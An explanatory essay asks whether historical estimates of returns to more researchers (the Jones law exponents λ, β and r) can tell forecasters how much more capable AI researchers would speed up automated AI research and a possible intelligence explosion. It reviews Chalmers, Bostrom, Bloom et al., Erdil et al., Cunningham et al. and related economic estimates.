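# Whether returns to smarter AI researchers can be inferred from returns to more researchers

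## The question and the three ways of adding research ability

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Forecasts of how fast the process could run rely on an older question from economics, which is how much more progress a field makes when more people work on it. Better AI adds workers to AI research, but it also makes each worker more able. Economists have often measured the effect of adding researchers but have rarely measured the effect of making them more able, and it is an open question whether the first effect can be used to estimate the second.

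The difference matters whenever a laboratory decides how to use a discovery. Suppose a laboratory runs an AI model as a researcher, and its staff find an algorithm that reaches the same ability with a model half the size. The smaller model takes half the computation to run, so the laboratory can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Under a scaling rule that DeepMind published in 2022, developers should increase a model's size and its training data in proportion. The half-sized model therefore also needs half the data, and training it takes a quarter of the computation. If the laboratory instead uses as much computation for training as before, it gets a model of the original size that does better research, and it can run as many copies as it originally did.

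Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, find both choices in the history of OpenAI's models. Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly cheaper and faster, while GPT-4 was more capable. They add that developers are generally much more excited by a model like GPT-4 than by one like Turbo. They also warn against counting the same gain in full toward both, because any part of it used to make a stronger model can't also be used to make the old one cheaper.

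Training efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has risen by a factor of about 700 since 2019, measured by the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from that year. Inference efficiency is how little computation it takes to run a model of a given ability, and it determines how many copies can run on given hardware. Many discoveries raise both, but some, such as storing a model's numbers at lower precision, raise only inference efficiency. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by training efficiency, so doubling training efficiency doubles effective compute, even without new chips.

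AI companies mostly want a better model, but the evidence is about the number of researchers. Companies have hired more researchers year after year while software improved, so the two trends can be compared. These records contain little about what happens when researchers become more able. Forecasters therefore estimate the return to more researchers and treat a gain in ability as equivalent to some number of extra researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, do this explicitly. They count a capability gain as one doubling of software if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of parallel copies would. They concede that this conversion rests on "speculative assumptions".

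### The proportionality thesis

The original argument for an intelligence explosion relied on machines becoming more intelligent, not more numerous. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke this argument into premises. If a system is somewhat more intelligent than its creator, and its extra intelligence brings a matching gain in design ability, it can create a successor that is ahead of it by at least the same margin, and the successor can do the same.

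The argument then depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever intelligence rises, or at least whenever it rises in the right way, the "capacity to design intelligent systems" rises in proportion. He doubts that this could hold for all possible systems and without limit, but he only needs it to hold for one class of systems that people can build, over however many generations it takes to get far beyond human level.

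Chalmers also lists ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Or intelligence may correlate poorly with design capacity, so a more intelligent system need not be a better designer. Economists have a good deal of evidence on diminishing returns, but it comes from adding researchers, not from making them smarter.

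The word "proportionate" raises a further difficulty because it presupposes a scale. Chalmers notes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He asks for a measure that fits ordinary intuitions, but he also offers a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a specific capacity, such as programming ability. This version asks whether systems with more of that capacity are proportionately better at making systems with more of it. It suits the present question better because one can ask whether a model has become better at designing training algorithms without first settling what general intelligence is.

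### Speed, numbers and quality

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so for him a system that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect does, "but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

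Bostrom had minds far beyond the human in view, but the division works just as well for small gains among researchers:

- A speed improvement makes the same researcher think faster and changes nothing about what that researcher can work out given enough time. Someone reads the logs of a failed training run and plans the next run in ten minutes, where the same plan used to take a day.
- A collective improvement, or increase in quantity, adds researchers of the same ability who work in parallel. Fifty people each try a different setting of the training algorithm on the same afternoon.
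- A quality improvement makes each researcher more able, at the same speed and in the same number. Someone looks at the fifty disappointing results and realises that the test set was flawed, which the other fifty would not have noticed with another month to think.

Speed and numbers are easy to quantify. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares them on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Extra people help when a task can be divided into parts, but even then the need to communicate reduces the gain. Quality is harder to quantify. The guide notes that it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor", especially since a system can become better in different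 ways.

The line between speed and quality is also less clear than the definitions suggest. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) gives the example of "anytime" algorithms, which produce better results the more computation they receive. With a fixed deadline, such an algorithm makes better decisions on a faster chip. An observer who saw only the decisions might call the system more intelligent, although the algorithm had not changed. Hutter concludes that the boundary is hard to draw. For research, a workable test is whether the slower researcher would eventually have reached the same result.

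### The Jones law of motion

Most quantitative forecasts start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of technology in a whole economy. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is the level of the software, usually some measure of its efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is the parallel penalty. It is below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work or wait for one another, an effect economists call stepping on toes. The exponent β measures how strongly further improvements get harder to find as the software gets better, an effect called fishing-out.

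The exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If λ is 0.6, one percent more researchers raise the rate of improvement by about 0.6 percent. The elasticity of that rate with respect to the existing software is 1−β.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed staff and a positive β, growth slows as A rises. For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which happens when the software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of labour. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. More generally, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Effort is cumulative because doubling the staff does not immediately double the software; 200 people working for a year count as twice the effort of 100 people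 working for a year.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) connect r to historical data in *Estimating Idea Production*. They show that when research inputs and software both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the inputs. The inputs are typically measured in full-time researchers or money. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI.

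Now let AI systems do all the research. If A stands for inference efficiency and the laboratory has a fixed stock of computation C, the number of copies it can run is proportional to A. Ord writes this as L = CA. Putting it into the law gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ−β). It rises with A exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is greater than 1. Below that point, fishing-out outpaces the growth of the workforce, and progress slows even though the laboratory runs more copies every month. (Ord gives the letter r to the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. It passes 1 at the same point as λ/β, but the two numbers otherwise differ, and readers who compare papers should check which one they have.)

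Eth and Davidson work through a toy case in which progress consists of papers and each copy of an AI researcher writes one a month. The copies never get in one another's way, so λ is 1. The laboratory starts with one copy, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months it has two copies. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next takes six papers, which two copies write in three months, and the one after takes eighteen, which four copies write in four and a half months. This corresponds to a β of about 1.6 and an r of about 0.6, and progress slows. If the requirement instead rises by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half, the doublings take two months, one and a half, and a little over one. This corresponds to a β of about 0.6 and an r of about 1.7, and progress accelerates.

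In this example, Eth and Davidson assume that the copies come to need less compute to run but never become more productive researchers. They point out that the toy model therefore leaves out capability gains.

Speed is easier to fit into the equation than quality. Davidson and Houlden consider an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each running at 30 times human speed. Their version of the law also includes computation for experiments, which halves the weight on labour. With λ at 0.6, the thirtyfold increase in numbers multiplies the pace of software progress by 2.8. The thirtyfold increase in speed multiplies it by 5.5, because the penalty for working in parallel doesn't apply to faster thinking. Quality doesn't vary in this example, since they define the AI systems as being as capable as the humans they replace.

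Ord says that a model in which A measures efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also spend their effort on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so where that worked better. That seems right, provided the estimate of r for extra copies is sound, but it doesn't show how far the true value exceeds the bound.

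Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as a separate variable from efficiency. The feedback then depends on the product of two elasticities: how much capability rises with efficiency, and how much the rate of algorithmic improvement rises with capability. They don't give a full formula for the second relationship because it depends on "the returns to intelligence", which they think researchers understand poorly. Instead, they hope to measure the second elasticity directly.

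The historical estimates of r do not measure that elasticity, because their L is usually a count of researchers. A laboratory that uses its discovery to run the better model still runs the same number of copies. Chalmers's thesis is about how much more each copy can design.

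## Estimates from historical numbers of researchers

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research that went into it. Erdil and colleagues use figures for the American economy from 1948 to 2014. Over that period total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by an average of 1.41% a year, and research input grew by 5.15%. Dividing gives an r of about 0.27. Research input doubled every 13 or 14 years and productivity about every 49, so it took between three and four doublings of research to double productivity once.

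The division is valid only when growth is steady, because otherwise L^λ and A^β rise at different rates. If a laboratory keeps a staff of 100 for ten years, its software still improves, though more slowly each year, while its research input doesn't grow. The estimate of r is then infinite, whatever the true value is, because the growth rate of software is divided by zero.

Real cases are less extreme, but the error can still be large. Between 2013 and 2024, the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, far above the threshold of 1. But progress was uneven, with a big jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full law to 255 measurements of the program's strength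 and allowed for random jumps, they got an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below the threshold, though not by a statistically significant margin.

### Falling research productivity and the sceptical argument

The best-known data on research effort come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divide research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree to get the number of researchers it could have hired. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by that number. In the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but by 2014 the industry needed 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep up that pace. Bloom and colleagues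 find similar declines in research productivity for most crops, for cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the firms they sampled.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad uses this record to argue against forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The hypothesis he criticises holds that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that its defenders haven't supported the growth assumptions it needs. One of his reasons, according to *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, is that people find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort. The chip data fit this pattern. Few technologies have improved as fast as chips, yet an 18-fold increase in effort only kept their growth rate constant. An explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad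 thinks a claim so far outside ordinary experience needs strong evidence, so he doesn't have to prove an explosion impossible, and a long record of falling research productivity is evidence against it.

The same chip data also imply an r of about 5, since transistor counts grew by about 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%. Bloom and colleagues assume a λ of 1 and report a β of 0.2 for chips, which likewise implies an r of 5. The estimate depends on whose research one counts, but it is well above 1 in every version. If each firm's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, effort grew by 4.8% a year and r is about 7. On their broadest measure, effort grew by 7.6% and r is 4.6. For Intel alone, the figures are 13.6% and 2.6.

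Falling research productivity is compatible with a high r. Productivity falls whenever β is positive and the technology improves, but a feedback loop still accelerates as long as the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh that fall. Suppose, unrealistically, that every doubling of transistor counts also doubled the number of chip researchers. At the historical pace of improvement, each researcher's productivity would fall by about 7% a year while the number of researchers grew by 35%, and progress would speed up. In reality, firms had to hire their researchers, so the workforce grew by only 7% a year, which just offset the fall in productivity. Whenever growth is constant, research productivity has to fall exactly as fast as research effort rises, whether r is 5 or 0.3. The 18-fold decline therefore can't show on its own that a feedback loop would fade.

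That answers one argument from the chip data, but not the whole sceptical case. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues report a β of 3.4 (3.1 in the version published in 2020), which makes r about 0.3. For corn, they report values between 4.5 and 7.2, which put r at roughly 0.2. If returns to AI software research were like those for corn, the loop would fade quickly. The chip figure also probably overstates what labour alone could do. Eth and Davidson estimate an r of 5 to 7 for the price of computing, but they note that factory experience and economies of scale also lowered prices, and that much of the extra research money paid for costlier experiments rather than more researchers.

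The estimate of r also depends on the unit of measurement. The OECD describes the choice of metric as the central issue in the dispute over these data. If Bloom and colleagues had counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of those on the whole chip, the growth rate and r would both have been half as large. An r above 1 is therefore meaningful only if A is measured in units such that doubling A doubles the labour available for research.

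### Estimates for AI and related software

Most of AI software has no accounts like those of the chip industry, so Erdil and colleagues count the authors who published in a field, using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. They measure output with published estimates of how fast efficiency doubled. These estimates give a single average growth rate per field, which is too little data to fit the law in the ordinary way. They therefore use a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it with the available data.

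| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | r by division | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

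Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. Its row measures how much data a system needs, not how much computation. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming is a standard optimisation method. Neither normally uses the neural networks behind current AI.

The intervals are wide, but the starting range was far wider, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5. A single growth rate per field narrows that range a great deal. We can't also test whether the Jones law fits the field, because the estimate already uses the only growth rate we have for it.

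In 2025, Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added one for language models. Chan and colleagues cite their central values, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The language model estimate is also the most relevant, since language models are the systems now taking over AI research.

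Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is about 1 to 4. They start from the computer vision estimate and compare it with a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. On problems with large datasets, the median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which implies an r of 4. They advise taking that figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

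They then consider what efficiency estimates leave out. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, could raise r by up to a factor of two. Capability improvements could plausibly double it again. Their estimate therefore includes the greater ability of better models, but they judged how much to add for it rather than measuring it. Davidson and Houlden later made further adjustments of this sort.

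### Why λ and β can't be separated

Averaged across the three subfields, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, which is hard to believe because the parallel penalty should keep λ at or below 1. Bloom and colleagues mention one economist who considered values above 1, on the grounds that researchers benefit from a larger network, but the AI data don't particularly support that idea.

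More likely, the data barely constrain λ. When software and labour both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1.4 with a β of 1 fits exactly as well as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5. The separate estimates then depend heavily on the range of values the researchers started from, and the range Erdil and colleagues used allowed λ to exceed 1. Their median estimates of λ run from 1.26 to 2.14, and the 90% interval for computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.02.

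Longer records don't necessarily help separate λ from β. The American productivity series has 67 annual figures, but output and research input rose almost together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the series is equivalent to only about three independent observations for this purpose. They can't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. Their Stockfish data do separate the exponents, giving 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, because testing and progress moved less closely together. But the input in that case is the number of tests run, so this λ doesn't measure the parallel penalty for people.

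This matters for forecasts because r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation and with no other bottleneck, the pace of software progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. The calculation uses the difference between λ and β, which is 0.39. If λ is instead 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, and r stays the same, then β is 0.43, the difference shrinks to 0.17, and the tenfold increase would take about three years.

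### Training efficiency and the number of copies

Estimates of r for AI mostly measure output as training efficiency, but inference efficiency determines how many copies of an AI can run. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how similar the returns to research are under the two measures.

The difference between training and inference efficiency could change the conclusion. Under DeepMind's scaling rule, if every improvement worked by shrinking the model, training efficiency would double twice each time inference efficiency doubled. An r of 1.4 for training would then mean an r of 0.7 for the number of copies, and a feedback loop that relied on extra copies would fade.

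Eth and Davidson expect training efficiency and inference efficiency to grow at similar rates in practice, because some improvements, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, mainly reduce the compute needed to run models. They cite OpenAI's measurements in image recognition, where inference efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. These measurements are good evidence for one field in the 2010s, but the evidence for language models is weaker. Training efficiency for language models is estimated to double every 8 months. The price of running a model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins.

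If a laboratory instead trains a better model, the number of copies stays the same. To complete the feedback loop in that case, Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, so that a model trained with twice the effective compute counts as twice as many researchers. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", and none of the historical estimates tests it.

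### Compute that grew alongside labour

AI companies were buying chips while they were hiring researchers. More chips let researchers run more and bigger experiments, and some discoveries help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gives large gains when training computation is high but fairly small ones when it is low. Chan and colleagues conclude that historical estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from computation, which would make r too high for a period in which the stock of chips barely grows.

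How much too high depends on whether labour can stand in for computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure this. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of research compute to staff when staff become one percent more expensive relative to compute. Their model gives a different condition for a software explosion in each of three cases:

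- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly easily, and the condition is the familiar one that λ exceeds β.
- If σ is exactly 1, extra labour still helps, but only in proportion to its weight in research. If compute has a weight of two thirds, r has to exceed 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall short.
- If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research effort however many researchers there are. An explosion then requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

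They collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. In their first model, the input is the amount of research compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. In their second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

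The disagreement comes from different assumptions about experiments, and there is too little data to tell which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

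They also treat all staff as equally able, which may matter more here than in the other estimates. Their second model includes a factor for how well researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones, but they hold it constant. Eth and Davidson report that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. A more able researcher might make such predictions from even smaller runs, or design an experiment that settles a question the first time. Adding researchers of the same ability would do less to relieve the shortage of computation.

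### Who counts as a researcher

An author count counts a student with one paper and the inventor of a major architecture as equal amounts of labour. It also misses company researchers who don't publish. If AI companies hired faster than universities while publishing less, the count would understate the growth in labour and make the estimate of r too high.

Deciding which researchers belong to a field raises a similar problem. Ideas from computer vision have helped language models, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people responsible for progress. Chan and colleagues note that this distorts the estimate of r only if the missing group grew at a different rate. But in a young field, the direction of the error may be predictable. Erdil and colleagues observe that narrow counts often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base. If the broad count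 is the right one, using a narrow count makes the estimate of r too low.

Researchers also choose where to work. If rapid progress makes a field look promising and attracts more researchers, the estimate mixes this effect with the effect of researchers on progress. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that changed the number of researchers for reasons unrelated to how promising the field looked. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish but didn't find a usable one.

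The average ability of researchers may also have changed. If the best people entered AI first and the boom then drew in weaker ones, effective labour grew more slowly than the headcount, so the true r is higher than the estimate. The true r is lower if the field's growing prestige and pay attracted stronger people. Eth and Davidson mention changing researcher quality as a source of error, but don't say whether it makes the estimate too high or too low.

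Bloom and colleagues partly correct for declining ability by dividing research spending by a standard wage based on graduate earnings. A researcher who earns half that wage counts as half a researcher, which works as long as pay reflects ability. They acknowledge that the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college. If so, the standard wage rose too slowly, which made their measure of research effort rise too fast and their estimate of r too low. They got similar results when they used income per person instead of graduate earnings. The author counts used for AI are not adjusted for ability.

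The computer vision estimate shows roughly how large the error could be. Efficiency there grew at a continuous rate of about 92% a year, and an r of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew at about 64%. If the average author became 10% less effective each year, effective labour grew at only about 54% and r rises to 1.7. If the average author became 10% more effective, r falls to about 1.25. For r to fall to 1, the average author would have to become a third more effective every year, or about 18 times more effective over the decade. Human talent can't have improved that much, but a count of authors also leaves out the better software tools and far greater computation that each author had by the end of the decade.

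## What headcount data settle and what they leave open

To find out what author counts reveal about more able researchers, one can add ability to the Jones law as a separate term. Cunningham and colleagues do this for AI labour and write the effective number of AI researchers as:

N = K·C^γ

K is the quantity of AI labour, measured by the computation a laboratory uses to run its models as researchers. C is the capability of those models. The exponent γ converts capability into copies, so a one percent rise in C helps research as much as running γ percent more copies. Suppose a new model has twice the C of the old one. A thousand copies of the new model then help research as much as two thousand copies of the old one if γ is 1, four thousand if γ is 2, and about 1,400 if γ is 0.5.

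A value of γ can be interpreted only if you know the scale of C. Replacing C with its square root doubles γ, although the models haven't changed. This is a version of Chalmers's worry about rescaled measures of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues base their scale on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They multiply C by about 2.7 for each extra point on the index, and infer from earlier experiments that γ is roughly 0.15 to 0.3 on that scale.

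### Why researcher counts can't reveal γ

Putting N in place of L in the Jones law and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

δ K^λ C^(γλ) A^(−β)

For human researchers, K is the headcount and C is their average ability. If average ability stays the same, C^(γλ) is a constant. It multiplies δ, which is also an unknown constant, so the data can't separate the two.

Suppose the number of researchers in a field doubles every year and software efficiency doubles three times every two years. One economist believes γ is 0.1 and another believes it is 3. Both calculate an r of 1.5, and both values of γ fit the records equally well. The economists disagree only about what would happen if the researchers became more able, which never happened during the period.

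If average ability did change, γ no longer drops out, but the records still don't reveal it. Write g for the growth rate of each quantity. With steady growth in software, the law requires that:

λ(g_K + γ g_C) = β g_A

Here γ, which measures how much ability matters, appears only multiplied by the growth of ability. The data would therefore look the same whether researchers improved quickly and ability mattered little, or they improved slowly and ability mattered a lot. An economist who knew the product could correct r for changing talent but still couldn't determine γ. Estimating γ requires a measure of ability, as well as teams or periods in which ability varied separately from headcount.

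Headcount records provide information about λ and β, but mostly about their ratio. Bloom and colleagues published a β of 3.1 for the American economy, assuming a λ of 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a λ of three quarters and therefore uses a β of 2.4, which leaves the ratio r almost unchanged at 0.31. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more general reason to focus on ratios. The level of technology has no natural unit, so data can determine the exponents only up to a common scale, but can determine their ratios directly.

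### The three-factor condition

Cunningham and colleagues ask when software progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips. If the level of software, A, rises by one percent, its growth rate increases only if dA/dt rises by more than one percent. The total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A must therefore exceed 1.

Better software affects the pace of discovery in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and in the Jones law the elasticity for this direct effect is 1−β. It also produces a more capable model, which adds to research effort, which in turn speeds up discovery. Elasticities multiply along a chain like this one. Write R for total research effort, ε(R,C) for the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and ε(C,A) for the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. The condition is then:

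(1−β) + λ·ε(R,C)·ε(C,A) > 1

Subtracting 1−β from both sides leaves β on the right. As long as β is positive, dividing by it gives:

(λ/β) · ε(R,C) · ε(C,A) > 1

The first term, λ/β, is the return to research, which is r measured against total research effort. Suppose it is 1.4, and that a one percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by two percent. If each percent of capability adds 0.4 percent to research effort, the product is 1.12 and progress accelerates. If it adds 0.3 percent, the product is 0.84 and progress slows, even though the return to research is the same.

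Only the return to research comes from historical inputs. Like Erdil and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They calculate the growth of research effort as an average over staff, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers, weighted by each input's share of research spending. These weights are reasonable if companies spend their budgets well, because a company that got more progress from its last dollar of chips than from its last dollar of salaries would move money into chips until the two were equal. Cunningham and colleagues assume that computation for running AI researchers was still a small share of spending in the period they use. Efficiency, staff and experimental computation have each roughly tripled every year, so their estimate of the return is about 1.

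Research effort responds to capability through γ. A one percent rise in C raises the effective number of AI researchers by γ percent. How much this adds to total effort depends on AI labour's share of that effort, which Cunningham and colleagues again measure by its share of spending. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its research budget on running models and γ is 0.3, a one percent gain in capability adds only 0.03 percent to research effort. They found no public data on that share, and it is probably changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

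Cunningham and colleagues call this the hardest of the three factors to measure, because it depends on the poorly understood returns to intelligence. Knowing how much research effort rises with a small gain over current models would be enough, and they propose a randomised trial to measure the productivity benefits of extra capability. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones also treats the "marginal returns to intelligence" as a separate quantity. He proposes measuring the opportunities in each field by linking them to AI benchmarks.

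It is easier to estimate how much capability improves with algorithmic efficiency. If only effective compute matters, doubling training efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training computation, and there is plenty of data on the effect of more computation. On the index that Cunningham and colleagues use, the elasticity is about 6.5, so ten times the training computation adds about 15 points. If the return to research is 1, the condition holds if one more point makes research about 15% more productive.

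The figure of 6.5 could be too high for a laboratory that has stopped adding chips, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training computation multiplied by either A, the level of algorithmic progress, or training computation, whichever is smaller. Once A exceeds training computation, better algorithms do not raise capability until the laboratory gets more chips.

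The product of the factors also doesn't depend on the units chosen. Counting transistors along one edge of a chip halves r, as the chip data showed, but it would also double the response of capability to the new measure, so the product stays the same. The scale of C cancels in the same way between the other two factors. We can therefore use an estimate of r from training efficiency, even though training efficiency isn't a number of researchers, as long as someone also measures how a gain in training efficiency affects research.

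Tadepalli divides AI progress differently but still has to supplement the input data. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of computation yields on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1. Each return is a measure of progress divided by the growth of research inputs. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22), and the intervals are wide enough that either return could be below 1. The threefold difference between the estimates comes from the measures of progress. For capability, Tadepalli had to use data on how long a task AI can complete, which came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

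### One stock of ideas for every researcher

Estimates of the return to research come from a period when people did nearly all the work. To apply them to AI researchers, Cunningham and colleagues assume that people, AI systems and experiments add up to a single quantity of research effort, and that the pace of discovery depends only on that quantity and on how good the software already is. Under these assumptions, a better model speeds up discovery only by contributing more effort. Once the software is twice as good, the next improvement is harder to find by the same factor for a person, a weak model and a strong one.

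The assumption could fail in either direction. If AI systems are good only at small code optimisations, they will use those up quickly while people still have new architectures to explore. Returns to AI effort would then fall faster than the human record implies. If a more able system can find ideas that no human researcher would have found, it has more ideas left to find than they do, and the human record understates the returns to AI effort.

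A little evidence suggests that current AI systems run out of ideas sooner than human researchers do. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train faster. From interviews with human contributors, METR estimated that each 1% speedup cost about $2,500 of human labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If that pattern is general, a return estimated from human effort is too high for these agents. But METR's cost curve for the agents comes from a single run on one task and can't show whether a better model would level off later.

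### Speed as the simpler case

Speed also makes a researcher more productive without adding to the headcount, but it is much easier to convert into copies. In the example from Davidson and Houlden, faster thinking helps more than extra copies, and the difference comes entirely from λ. Labour, which enters their equation with an exponent of 0.5, is the number of parallel researchers raised to the power λ, multiplied by the speed at which they think. With λ at 0.6:

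- 30 times as many copies multiply progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3, or 2.8.
- 30 times faster thinking multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Together they make progress about 15 times faster.

Speed avoids the parallel penalty because the work happens in sequence. Thirty researchers who start on the same morning can't use what the others will discover that afternoon. Several may run the same test, and others may spend the day on a method that a colleague is about to show doesn't work. A single researcher who thinks 30 times as fast does a month's thinking in a day, and each step can use the results of the one before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. A manufacturer that doubles every input can at least double its output, whereas a second research team that makes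 the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing.

The other exponent, the 0.5 on labour, still applies to faster thinking, because a training run takes just as long however quickly the researcher reads the results. Trammell points out that some of the computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only something like a faster chip shortens each one.

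These exponents also show how many copies it would take to match a gain in speed. If λ is 0.6, a laboratory would need 30^(1/0.6) times as many copies, or about 290, to match thinking 30 times faster. Speed therefore has an exponent of 1/λ, or about 1.7, in the effective-labour formula. This follows from the definition of speed, since a researcher who thinks twice as fast does in one day what would otherwise take two. But the conversion depends on λ, which the headcount data determine poorly. If λ were 0.9, about 44 times as many copies would be enough.

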